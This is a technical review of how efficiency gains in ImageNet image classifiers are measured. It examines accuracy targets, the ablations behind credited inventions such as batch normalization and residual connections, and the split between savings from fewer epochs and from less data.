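The gap between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet also shrinks as the target gets harder, which is the opposite of what happens in the invented example. The gap is 20-fold at AlexNet's accuracy and sevenfold at ResNet-50's. Much of this difference arises because ResNet-50 is larger than the easier target requires. Hernandez and Brown made a shallower, narrower ResNet-50 and gave it smaller images, and it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. Using that version reduces the 20-fold gap to about ninefold. The difference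 between ninefold and sevenfold is too small to mean much because EfficientNet-B0's epoch count is only four.

A fair curve for an old method should therefore use the best network size at each compute budget. If the size is fixed, the method can look worse than it is just because that size was a poor choice for the budget.

### Halving times from the fitted model

Erdil and Besiroglu use their regression to make the case that the target matters. They calculated the halving time for five levels of top-1 accuracy:

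| Target, top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

They conclude that such estimates can differ by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy target. Nearly all of that range comes from the last row of the table. Between targets of 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by only about 30%.

Even this milder trend has weak support. The figures apparently come from the fitted formula rather than from training any networks, and in that formula better methods can act like extra compute (the drift a₁) or like extra images (the drift b₁). Solving the formula for the compute needed at a fixed accuracy P gives

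halving time = ln 2 × a₂ ÷ [a₁ + b₁ × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − P/s)]

where a₂ is the effect of more compute and s is the highest accuracy the formula allows for a given number of images. For ImageNet's images and the methods of 2017, s is 0.867, and the published coefficients reproduce the first four rows to within a tenth of a month. The multiplier on b₁ is 0.4 at a target of 60% and 4.2 at 84%, so the whole trend comes from b₁. The interval for b₁ includes zero and negative values. If b₁ were zero, the halving time would be eight months at every target the old methods could reach. If it were negative, harder targets would show slower progress.

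The last row is outside the formula's useful range. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the formula caps accuracy at 87.8% even with 2022 methods, so a target of 88% is out of reach at any level of compute. A halving time of 0.7 months would mean that the compute required falls roughly 250,000-fold every year. It makes more sense to treat this row as a case where no factor exists.

At the 60% target, which is close to AlexNet's accuracy, the estimate is still only half of the retraining study's 16 months, so the choice of target alone can't explain the gap between the two studies.

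### Gains before a capability first appears

Retraining studies measure gains only from the point when some system first reaches the target, so they exclude whatever computation AlexNet itself saved over the methods of 2011. Hernandez and Brown argue that, far enough back, the only known way to solve a problem is to search through every possibility, and that moving from that to a practical algorithm saves an astronomical amount of computation. They infer that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards, and that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more.

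No one has measured how the error of the 2011 classifiers changes at larger scale. It might have levelled off above AlexNet's, in which case no factor exists, or it might have kept falling, in which case the factor could be modest. The argument from exhaustive search adds little here, because it concerns the total gain over an unlimited past and doesn't give the rate in the years just before 2012.

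A bias in the other direction makes progress after the first success look faster. The first system to reach an accuracy target is seldom efficient, because its designers are trying to reach the target at all. Some of the later reduction in compute comes from removing waste, such as AlexNet's final epochs, which barely improved its accuracy.

Lowering the accuracy target so that older systems qualify wouldn't necessarily show AlexNet's efficiency gain over them. The winning entry of 2011 had a top-5 accuracy of 74.2%. At that level, a hand-designed classifier may well have needed less compute than a large neural network, so AlexNet's efficiency factor might be below 1, even though it would be enormous or undefined at a target a few points higher.

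Hernandez and Brown suggest estimating the hidden gain by fitting a curve to the old method's results and extending it to the new accuracy. This is reasonable if the old method has been tested over a wide range of compute and the curve doesn't bend soon beyond that range. Newer studies often still start from the first system to reach the target. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts AI systems on a common scale of capability, checks its fitted rate of progress by finding the first system at a given level and then later ones that matched it with less compute. This check leaves out any gains made before that first system.

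### Whether the curves are parallel

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) has the best-known evidence for parallel curves. It reports that when networks were trained on increasing portions of several datasets, error fell as a power of the number of training examples. In language modelling and speech recognition, changing the network's design raised or lowered the curve but barely changed the exponent. If the same were true of image classifiers, and of compute as well as data, one efficiency factor would apply to all accuracy targets. But the ImageNet experiments covered only ResNets, so they don't show whether other designs share the exponent.

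The same experiments gave an exponent of −0.309 for top-1 error and −0.488 for top-5 error, so halving the error takes 9.4 times as many photographs for top-1 and 4.1 times as many for top-5. The efficiency factor compares compute rather than error, so it is the same for both measures as long as they rank the networks alike.

More recent studies of image classifiers have found different slopes. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compares very small convolutional networks of two designs, one based on MobileNetV2, and finds that error falls at significantly different rates as the number of weights grows. It tests only eight sizes of one design and ten of the other, too few to establish that the curves are power laws. *Model Steering* (2025) describes a way of training image-and-text networks with help from an already trained one. With this method, ImageNet error fell faster as compute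 increased than it did with the standard method.

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. Neither was trained on ImageNet's labels, but both can classify its photographs by matching them to the category names. The team trained networks of 15 configurations on up to 3 billion examples, adjusted the learning rate and other settings for each run, and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget. The two models' curves crossed between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations on all three training datasets, with CLIP more accurate at smaller budgets and MaMMUT at larger ones.

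The fitted curves imply these factors for replacing CLIP with MaMMUT:

| ImageNet error | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.2 |
| below 11% | none, because CLIP's curve levels off at 11.1% |

MaMMUT appears to reduce efficiency when measured at 50% error and to double it at 20%. The figure for 20% is less certain than the others because it depends on extrapolating the curves. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a large MaMMUT on 12.8 billion examples, it reached 80.3% accuracy instead of the predicted 82%, which they attribute to repeating the same images many times. Estimates for language models also vary with the target. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer's advantage over an older design was 7.9-fold at one target and 29-fold at a stricter one.

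Curves can also cross when the network is the same. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, plotted two ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet that used the same optimiser and ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves crossed several times, even when they compared only the lowest error each run had reached so far. Which run was faster therefore depends on the error chosen as the target.

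For some pairs of networks, the accuracy target affects the size of the efficiency gain but not which network is more efficient. When Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against compute, GoogLeNet was above AlexNet throughout, and ResNet-50 was above VGG-11.

### Which targets are informative

Scaling studies suggest avoiding targets near either end of the range. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained networks with 5 million to 2 billion weights and found that the best results at each budget followed

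error = a × (compute + d)^−b + c

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant d flattens the start of the curve, because even a network with almost no training gets some answers right by chance. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reports that ResNets also have a flat start, and do little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per category. Zhai and colleagues found that the curve between the two ends is a straight line on logarithmic scales over more than a hundredfold range of compute.

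Where the curve is nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the invented example, moving the target from 25.0% to 24.5% error raises the old method's compute by 22%. In the version that levels off at 25%, moving it from 27.0% to 26.5% raises the compute 18-fold. Ordinary variation between runs could produce a half-point difference, so an efficiency factor measured on the flat part of the curve would be unreliable.

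Another problem with an ImageNet target as high as 90% is that it might largely measure how well a network reproduces the quirks of the original labels. The largest network in Zhai and colleagues' study scored 90.45%, compared with 88.55% for an earlier vision transformer. On a version of the test with corrected labels, the two scored 90.81% and 90.72%.

The accuracy at which an old design stops improving also depends on its training methods. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets of many sizes on ImageNet for 350 epochs. Error fell roughly as a power of the operations per image among the smaller networks, but this trend did not hold among the larger ones. They also raised one ResNet's top-1 accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only the training methods. At a target of 82%, an efficiency factor can be calculated for this network only if the better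 training counts as part of the old method.

AlexNet's accuracy is far from both ends of the accuracy range, but modern networks pass it within a few epochs, while the learning rate is still high. Dahl and colleagues consider an improvement irrelevant in most cases if it affects only the start of training. Counting epochs is also less precise at this target. One epoch is a quarter of EfficientNet-B0's run to AlexNet's accuracy, but only 1.4% of EfficientNet-B1's run to ResNet-50's accuracy.

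Dahl and colleagues recommend targets close to the best accuracy that standard methods reliably reach. To set one, they tuned four common optimisers with 200 trials each, reran the best setting 20 times with different random seeds and took the median of the lowest validation errors. The median prevents a lucky run from setting a target that others can seldom match. They accept that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and think researchers should therefore agree on it before the comparison starts.

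That procedure compares optimisers on a fixed network. In a history that begins in 2012, AlexNet can never reach a target near the current best. One alternative is to change targets along the way. At AlexNet's accuracy, the gain up to the end of 2015 was 4.3-fold, from GoogLeNet. At ResNet-50's accuracy, the gain from then until 2019 was about sevenfold. Multiplying the two gives a 30-fold gain over seven years, or a halving of the compute needed every 17 months. This total still omits whatever ResNet saved by reaching 92.9% in the first place.

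## Experiments that isolate single changes to networks and training

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, architecture search and appropriate scaling. To show how much one of these contributed, a researcher has to run an ablation, changing it while holding everything else fixed. Hernandez and Brown ran a few ablations but relied mainly on reports from each network's designers, and some of those reports include controlled comparisons.

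### Batch normalization

Each layer of a network works on numbers produced by the layers before it, and during training these numbers can grow or shrink out of control. Batch normalization rescales them at every step. For each channel, the computer collects the values at all grid positions in all images of the current batch, finds their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value x with

y = γ × (x − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β

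The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can restore the original scale if that works better.

If a channel holds the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5, and batch normalization turns them into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before scaling by γ and shifting by β. Multiplying the layer's weights by ten would change the original values to 20, 40, 60 and 80 but leave the normalized values the same, so large weights can't make the values grow from one layer to the next. After training, the network uses fixed averages in place of the batch's mean and variance, and normalization needs only one multiplication and one addition per value.

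In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) tested the method on ImageNet with a variant of GoogLeNet called Inception. They counted how many training steps, of 32 images each, the network took to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy.

| Version | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Approximate epochs | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 770 | 72.2% |
| With normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 330 | 72.7% |
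| With normalization and a new recipe | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 52 | 73.0% |
| The same, with a still higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 67 | 74.8% |

The well-known claim of 14 times fewer steps compares the first and third rows. Normalization alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. To get the rest, Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold and made it decay six times faster, removed dropout, weakened the penalty on large weights, distorted the training images less, shuffled them more thoroughly and dropped an older kind of normalization.

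Normalization made at least one of these changes possible, the higher learning rate. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold in the original Inception, its weights grew until they overflowed the computer's number format. A fair estimate of normalization's effect in this experiment is therefore a factor of between 2.3 and 14.

The 14-fold figure is also large partly because the baseline was slow. The unnormalized Inception took about 770 epochs to reach 72.2%, its highest accuracy, so the comparison uses a point where its learning curve had flattened. AlexNet's accuracy is about 15 points lower, and the experiment doesn't show how many steps normalization would save at that level.

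### Residual connections

Extra layers shouldn't make a network worse on its training images, because they could simply pass their input on unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that very deep networks nevertheless had higher training error than shallower ones. Their solution was to add each block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

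Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. The added x follows an identity path, also called a shortcut or skip connection. To pass its input through unchanged, a block only has to learn F(x) = 0, which is easier than learning to copy x through several layers.

To test this, He and colleagues trained networks of 18 and 34 layers with and without identity paths. Their top-1 errors on ImageNet, averaged over ten crops per image, were:

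| Depth | Multiply-adds per image | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The two networks in each row had the same number of weights and the same arithmetic, apart from the additions on the identity path. All four used batch normalization, so this is one of the cleanest ablations on the list. At 34 layers, the identity path lowered the error by 3.5 points. The 34-layer plain network had a higher error than the 18-layer one despite using twice the arithmetic, and tripling the number of training steps didn't fix this.

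Neither plain network reached 26% error, so no efficiency factor can be calculated for that target. AlexNet's error is above 40%, which the plain 18-layer network easily beats. Identity paths therefore can't have been essential at that level, and MobileNet, which has none, needed 11 times less compute than AlexNet. Identity paths may still have saved some epochs, because the 18-layer residual network learned faster at the start than the plain one, but He and colleagues don't quantify this.

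### Disputes over why normalization helps

Ioffe and Szegedy thought that normalization worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Each update to a layer changes the inputs of later layers, which then have to adapt. Keeping the mean and variance of those inputs fixed should make adapting easier.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps training by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and added random noise after each normalization layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The noise made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the network trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise and much better than the unnormalized one. They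 propose that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so a large step in the calculated direction is more likely to reduce the error.

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, also emphasise large steps, concluding that most of the benefit of normalization comes from the higher learning rate it allows. With batch normalization, their 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, the network needed a rate of 0.0001 and about 2,400 epochs, and was still less accurate. When they trained the normalized network at the lower rate, it did no better than the unnormalized one.

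In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) argue that normalization helps residual networks mainly by giving them a better starting point, rather than by allowing higher learning rates. They found that with small batches and a fixed number of epochs, the best learning rate was similar with and without normalization, and well below the highest rate at which either network was stable. At the start of training, the variance of the activations in an unnormalized residual network doubles at every block, reaching about 2^ℓ after ℓ blocks. With normalization on the residual branch F(x), each block adds only about 1, so the variance reaches about ℓ. The branch then contributes just 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance leaving block ℓ, so deep blocks initially pass on their input almost unchanged.

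If this is right, anything else that shrinks the branch should work too. De and Smith removed normalization and multiplied each branch by an adjustable number that started at zero, a one-line change they call SkipInit. It was enough to train a network of 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10. They then trained a version of ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet and compared top-1 accuracy at three batch sizes:

| Method | 256 images | 1,024 images | 4,096 images |
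|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 75.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| SkipInit | 74.9% | 74.6% | 70.8% |

At the usual batch size of 256, normalization made little difference to accuracy. At 4,096 it raised accuracy by four points, because large batches require high learning rates. This suggests that the roughly 15-fold difference in epochs that Bjorck and colleagues found was due partly to poor initialization of their unnormalized network, and that more careful initialization might have removed much of it.

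The theory of batch normalization is still unsettled. In *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, Dannemann and Junike (2025) give a counterexample to a claim about starting weights that they attribute to Santurkar and Tsipras. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) proposes that normalization allows larger stable learning rates by stopping a layer's inputs from concentrating in a single dominant direction.

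How much normalization contributed to the 44-fold gain depends on how well an efficient network trains without it. Hernandez and Brown tried several times to train a ShuffleNet without normalization but couldn't get it to learn. They suspected that it needed more careful starting weights, which fits De and Smith's ImageNet results.

### Network size and shape

Tan and Le tested their scaling rule by enlarging four networks in depth, width or image resolution alone, or in all three together.

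| Network | Multiply-adds after enlarging | Best single dimension | All three together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.2–2.3 billion | 74.2% (width) | 75.6% | 1.4 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.1–1.3 billion | 76.8% (depth) | 77.4% | 0.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | 15–17 billion | 78.1% (depth) | 78.8% | 0.7 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.8–1.9 billion | 79.1% (resolution) | 81.1% | 2.0 points |

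Joint scaling outperformed the alternatives in every comparison, but its advantage was largest for EfficientNet-B0, the network on which Tan and Le had tuned the proportions. EfficientNet-B1, a jointly enlarged version of B0, reached 79.1% accuracy with 0.70 billion multiply-adds. Enlarging only the images took 1.9 billion, or 2.7 times as many, to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown read a reduction of fivefold or more from a chart of the same experiment. The ratio grows at higher accuracies, where enlarging a single dimension brings almost no further improvement.

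At AlexNet's accuracy the saving comes from shrinking a network instead. The smaller ResNet-50 that Hernandez and Brown tested was 1.4 times shallower and 1.2 times narrower than the original, and its images were 1.3 times smaller on each side. By the cost formula for convolutions, this reduces the operations per image by a factor of

1.4 × 1.2² × 1.3² ≈ 3.4

The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell only 2.1-fold, so the smaller network must have needed about 1.6 times as many epochs. The change raises ResNet-50's efficiency factor from 2.2 to about 4.7. This is the only successful ablation supporting the attribution that measures the training compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

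### How firmly the evidence supports the attribution

"Sparsity" in the list means connecting each output to only some of the inputs, as grouped filters do. The support for the five items is uneven:

| Credited change | Saving cited | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 4.3-fold, GoogLeNet's entire gain over AlexNet | The designers' accounts of GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet |
| Batch normalization | 14-fold | An ablation at a higher accuracy, with several other changes to the recipe |
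| Residual connections | None | Their presence in ShuffleNet and EfficientNet |
| Architecture search | 1.8-fold, EfficientNet-B0's entire gain over ShuffleNet v2 | The designers' account of EfficientNet |
| Scaling | 2.1-fold; fivefold or more | An ablation at AlexNet's accuracy; an ablation at higher accuracies |

Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that designers have an incentive to emphasise what is new in their work, and that a more thorough study would have removed each feature in turn while controlling for network size.

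The figures for sparsity and architecture search are the weakest, since each is the whole difference between two networks, attributed to one idea. EfficientNet-B0 also had its own training recipe. The MobileNet comparison of split and ordinary convolutions is better evidence for sparsity because almost nothing else changed, but the attribution doesn't use it.

Some of the 4.3-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown credit to sparsity in GoogLeNet probably came from batch normalization. The original 2014 network predates batch normalization, but the version supplied with PyTorch includes it. Hernandez and Brown took most of their networks from PyTorch, so they probably trained that version.

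#### Why the factors don't multiply

Multiplying the cited savings, with the lower figure for scaling, gives

4.3 × 14 × 1.8 × 2.1 ≈ 230,

about five times the gain that Hernandez and Brown measured. Part of the excess arises because the factors refer to different networks and accuracy targets. The 2.1-fold gain from scaling, for example, came from correcting an oversized ResNet-50, whereas ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-B0 were already about the right size for AlexNet's accuracy.

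Even on one network at one target, the factors wouldn't necessarily multiply, because some inventions have the same effect. Normalization and SkipInit both shrink the residual branch, so a network with one gains less from the other. Other inventions work only in combination. In the Inception experiment, raising the learning rate without normalization made training fail, but raising it with normalization was part of a sixfold saving. Normalization therefore accounts for a 2.3-fold saving if it is added before the recipe changes, but for nearly all of the saving if it is added after them.

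Hernandez and Brown assume that ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain is the product of gains from sparsity, normalization and residual connections. They credit sparsity with a factor of at least 4.3, which leaves 5.8 for the other two combined. The 14-fold figure for normalization alone is larger than that. They warn that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

Fully separating the effects of the five changes would require training a network with each of their 32 combinations, choosing a good learning rate for each, and averaging each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be added. Nobody has done this, and some combinations might not train at all. The five changes also exclude the learning-rate schedule, even though smoothing it often improved measured efficiency two- to fourfold, as much as several of the five did.

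### Better recipes for ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has stayed in use for so long that its results show how far training recipes have improved. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study from Amazon with a different lead author from the ResNet paper, raised its top-1 accuracy from 75.9% to 79.3% in steps:

| Version | Top-1 accuracy |
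|---|---|
| Baseline, 120 epochs | 75.87% |
| With larger batches, 16-bit numbers and adjustments to suit them | 76.21% |
| With small changes to the network (ResNet-50-D) | 77.16% |
| With a smooth, cosine-shaped fall in the learning rate | 77.91% |
| With label smoothing | 78.31% |
| With mixup and distillation, 200 epochs | 79.29% |

Label smoothing trains the network to assign a little probability to the wrong categories, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Only part of the improvement comes from the recipe. ResNet-50-D, which needs about 13% more operations per image, accounts for nearly one of the 3.4 points. The last step also requires a larger, already trained network as a teacher.

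One adjustment for larger batches is to set the final scale γ of each residual block to zero at the start of training, so that the block initially passes on its input unchanged. This added 0.4 points of accuracy with batches of 1,024 images. SkipInit is based on the same principle. Larger batches and 16-bit numbers also cut the time per epoch from 13.3 minutes to 4.4, a threefold speedup that doesn't appear in a count of operations.

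With all the tricks, ResNet-50 beat SE-ResNeXt-50, a newer design with the same operation count that reached 78.9% with a standard recipe.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the network unchanged and used neither a teacher nor extra images. Their longest recipe reached 80.4% accuracy in 600 epochs. They also published recipes of 300 and 100 epochs, and the 100-epoch recipe trains on images 160 pixels wide instead of 224. The compute figures below assume 3.86 billion multiply-adds for a 224-pixel image, or 4.3 billion for ResNet-50-D.

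| Recipe | Epochs | Training compute (10¹⁸ multiply-adds) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 90 | 1.3 | about 76% |
| *Bag of Tricks*, all changes | 200 | 3.3, plus the teacher | 79.3% |
| *ResNet strikes back*, short | 100, on smaller images | 0.8 | 78.1% |
| *ResNet strikes back*, medium | 300 | 4.4 | 79.8% |
| *ResNet strikes back*, long | 600 | 8.9 | 80.4% |

The short recipe is two percentage points more accurate than the standard recipe and uses about 43% less compute. The long recipe uses nearly seven times as much compute as the standard one, and going from 300 to 600 epochs doubles the compute but adds only 0.6 points.

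In experiments by Bello and colleagues, longer training improved accuracy only when combined with measures against memorising the training images, such as label smoothing and RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the images. Without these measures, extending the training of a 200-layer ResNet from 90 epochs to 350 lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8%, because the network began to memorise its training images. The measures also affected one another. Adding dropout to the others lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and then reducing the weight decay, an older penalty on large weights, raised it by 1.5 points.

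These measures probably save little or no training compute when the target is AlexNet's accuracy. A network reaches that accuracy within a few epochs, long before it can memorise a million photographs, and blended or distorted images are harder to learn from. Ioffe and Szegedy reduced their distortions for a similar reason. Their network trained on each image fewer times, so they wanted the images to be more realistic.

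### Weight averaging

Averaging the weights from different points in the same training run is another way to reach a given accuracy sooner. While a high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating, their average is often closer to a good solution than any single set. Kaddour (2022), in *Stop Wasting My Time!*, saved ResNet-50's weights after each epoch of a standard 90-epoch run and averaged the latest six sets. The averaged network reached about 66% top-1 accuracy roughly 40 epochs before the network without averaging, which saved about 68 hours of GPU time.

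The advantage shrank towards the end of training, and the averaged network reached the final accuracy of about 76% hardly any earlier. By then the learning rate was so low that the weights were barely changing. Averaging and lowering the learning rate remove much the same fluctuations, so their savings overlap too. A recipe designed for 50 epochs might also reach 66% early without averaging, but Kaddour didn't test this.

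Averaging weights also seems poorly suited to training a network only to AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 passed that level after eight epochs in the retraining study, so averaging weights from six epochs would include some very poor early ones. In a language-model experiment, Kaddour found that averaging during the first phase of training made results worse.

### Modern methods on a 1989 digit reader

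In 2022 Andrej Karpathy applied modern methods to a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original network was trained on 7,291 images and misread 5.0% of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy didn't have the original images, so he assembled a similar set from a later collection and shrank the digits to 16 × 16 pixels. A faithful copy of the 1989 network and its training method had an error rate of 4.09% on this set.

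Karpathy then kept the size of the network and the training images the same but updated the rest. The changes included a modern optimiser and loss function, small random shifts of the images, dropout, and the activation function that AlexNet uses. The error rate fell from 4.09% to 1.59%, a reduction of about 60%. Some of this came from training for 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which took about 3.5 times the compute. An efficiency factor can't be calculated from the rerun without knowing how much training the modern version needed to reach 4.09%. Increasing the number of training images about sevenfold lowered the error rate further, to 1.25%.

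## Fewer operations or less data as the source of the gain

People use "data efficiency" for three different quantities: how many times a network passes through its training images (epochs), how many distinct images it needs, and how many of those images need labels. Hernandez and Brown mean the first. EfficientNet-B0 reached AlexNet's accuracy in 4 epochs instead of 90, so it processed about 5 million images instead of 115 million. Both networks trained on the same 1.28 million labeled images, so the 44-fold gain is not evidence that newer networks need fewer distinct images or fewer labels.

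### Epochs and operations per image

Training compute is proportional to the number of epochs times the operations per image, so the efficiency factor is the product of two smaller factors. For EfficientNet-B0 they are

(90 ÷ 4) × (0.77 ÷ 0.39) = 22.5 × 1.97 ≈ 44.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each part can be expressed as a share of the whole:

share due to fewer epochs = log 22.5 ÷ log 44.4 ≈ 82%

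In other words, the 44-fold gain consists of about 5.5 halvings of compute, 4.5 from fewer epochs and one from fewer operations per image. The same calculation for all the record-holders gives:

| Network | Halvings from fewer epochs | Halvings from fewer operations per image | Share due to fewer epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 3.5 | −1.4 | 165% |
| MobileNet | 3.0 | 0.4 | 87% |
| ShuffleNet | 1.9 | 2.5 | 44% |
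| ShuffleNet v2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 47% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |

Fewer training epochs account for more than 100% of GoogLeNet's gain. GoogLeNet needs 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, which offset part of the saving from fewer epochs.

The weaknesses in the measurement have little effect on the 82% share. If AlexNet's run had ended at epoch 62, when its accuracy had almost stopped rising, the share would be 80%. It would be 83% if EfficientNet-B0 had needed three epochs, and 81% if it had needed five.

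The choice of networks matters much more. EfficientNet-B0, which took the record from ShuffleNet v2, needed a fifth as many epochs but 2.8 times as many operations per image. MobileNet and the first ShuffleNet each used fewer operations per image but more epochs than the previous record-holder. Designers can to some extent trade operations per image for epochs by changing the size of the network, since a larger network often learns more from each epoch.

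The share of the gain that comes from fewer epochs also depends on the starting point. Measured from GoogLeNet, EfficientNet-B0's gain is tenfold, and only 30% of it comes from fewer epochs. Most of the fall in epochs had therefore happened by the time of GoogLeNet, or slightly later, since the version that Hernandez and Brown trained probably included batch normalization, which was introduced after the original GoogLeNet. Most of the fall in operations per image came afterwards.

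### Progress that acts like more compute or more images

Erdil and Besiroglu divide the gain differently, by the two yearly drifts in their formula. They use "compute-augmenting" for progress that acts like extra compute and "data-augmenting" for progress that acts like extra training images. Their Shapley values credit each kind with a share of the improvement between two networks. Four of their eleven pairs show the range:

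| From | To | Compute-augmenting | Data-augmenting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 5.2% | 11 |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 36.0% | 5.6% | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 29.2% | 6.0% | 5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 24.2% | 6.1% | 4 |

(ViT-e is a very large vision transformer. The rest of each improvement comes from actual increases in compute and images.)

Across all the pairs, compute-augmenting progress accounts for 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-augmenting inventions may have become relatively less important as budgets grew. The falling ratio is weak evidence for this, because it would fall even if both kinds of progress continued at constant rates. Extra effective compute raises accuracy less when a network already has plenty.

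This result is compatible with the 82% share for fewer epochs, which Hernandez and Brown describe as a gain in data efficiency, because the two papers use different definitions. Erdil and Besiroglu define data as the number of images in the training set, however often the network sees them, and count every epoch towards compute. A network that needs 4 epochs instead of 90 therefore uses 22.5 times less compute but the same amount of data. Under these definitions, both parts of the 44-fold gain are savings in compute.

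The estimate for data-augmenting progress is also very uncertain. The interval for its yearly drift includes zero and negative values, so the results are compatible with no such progress or even a decline. Erdil and Besiroglu say the data terms are hard to estimate because their sample is small.

The lack of variety in dataset sizes probably makes the two drifts harder to separate. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 all trained on the same 1.28 million images, so comparing them can't show the effect of more images. Among such networks, both drifts raise accuracy over time, and the fit can separate them only by how the rise differs between networks with little compute and networks with a lot. Later networks that trained on much larger datasets also used far more compute, so the effects of data and compute are hard to separate there too.

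### Training on fewer distinct images

Experiments that shrink the training set give more direct evidence. Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained ResNet-200, a very deep network, on random subsets of ImageNet. They tuned the training settings for each subset and heavily distorted the images to make up for having fewer of them.

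| Share of ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| 2% | 34.8% | 59.9% |
| 5% | 50.6% | 75.2% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 70.3% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 93.1% |
| 100% | 80.2% | 95.2% |

AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy lies between the results for 5% and 10% of the training images, so by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 10 to 20 times fewer photographs. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) lists a smaller network, an ordinary ResNet-50, that reached 80.4% top-5 accuracy with 10% of the images. Newer methods need fewer distinct images, but the 44-fold estimate doesn't measure this.

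A 10- to 20-fold reduction over seven years is equivalent to a halving every 19 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate for data-augmenting progress is that the logarithm of effective data grows by 0.376 a year, which is equivalent to a halving every 22 months. Their interval is wide, so the agreement may well be luck.

It is also suspicious because Erdil and Besiroglu's formula seems to understate the value of images. Their coefficients imply that a 2019 network with 80.2% accuracy would lose less than two points if it had a tenth of the images and the same compute, and about four points if its compute also fell tenfold. ResNet-200 actually lost 17.7 points. The additional images in their data came largely from outside ImageNet, and these probably help less with ImageNet's categories than ImageNet's own photographs do.

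Adding training images gives steadily diminishing returns. When the training set grew from 20% to 100% of ImageNet, ResNet-200's top-5 error fell from 10.6% to 4.8%, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of −0.49. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reported almost the same exponent, −0.488, for other ResNets.

#### Choosing which images to drop

Pruning a training set means choosing which photographs to discard instead of discarding them at random. The aim is to lose less accuracy than random selection would. Training ResNet-200 on a random half of ImageNet lowered its top-1 accuracy by 4.3 points.

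A smaller training set doesn't reduce compute by itself, because the network can pass through it more often. EfficientNet-B0's 5 million image presentations would take the same compute whether they were 4 passes through all of ImageNet or 16 passes through a quarter of it. Pruning the dataset saves compute only if the network learns more from each presentation of the remaining images than it would have from the discarded ones.

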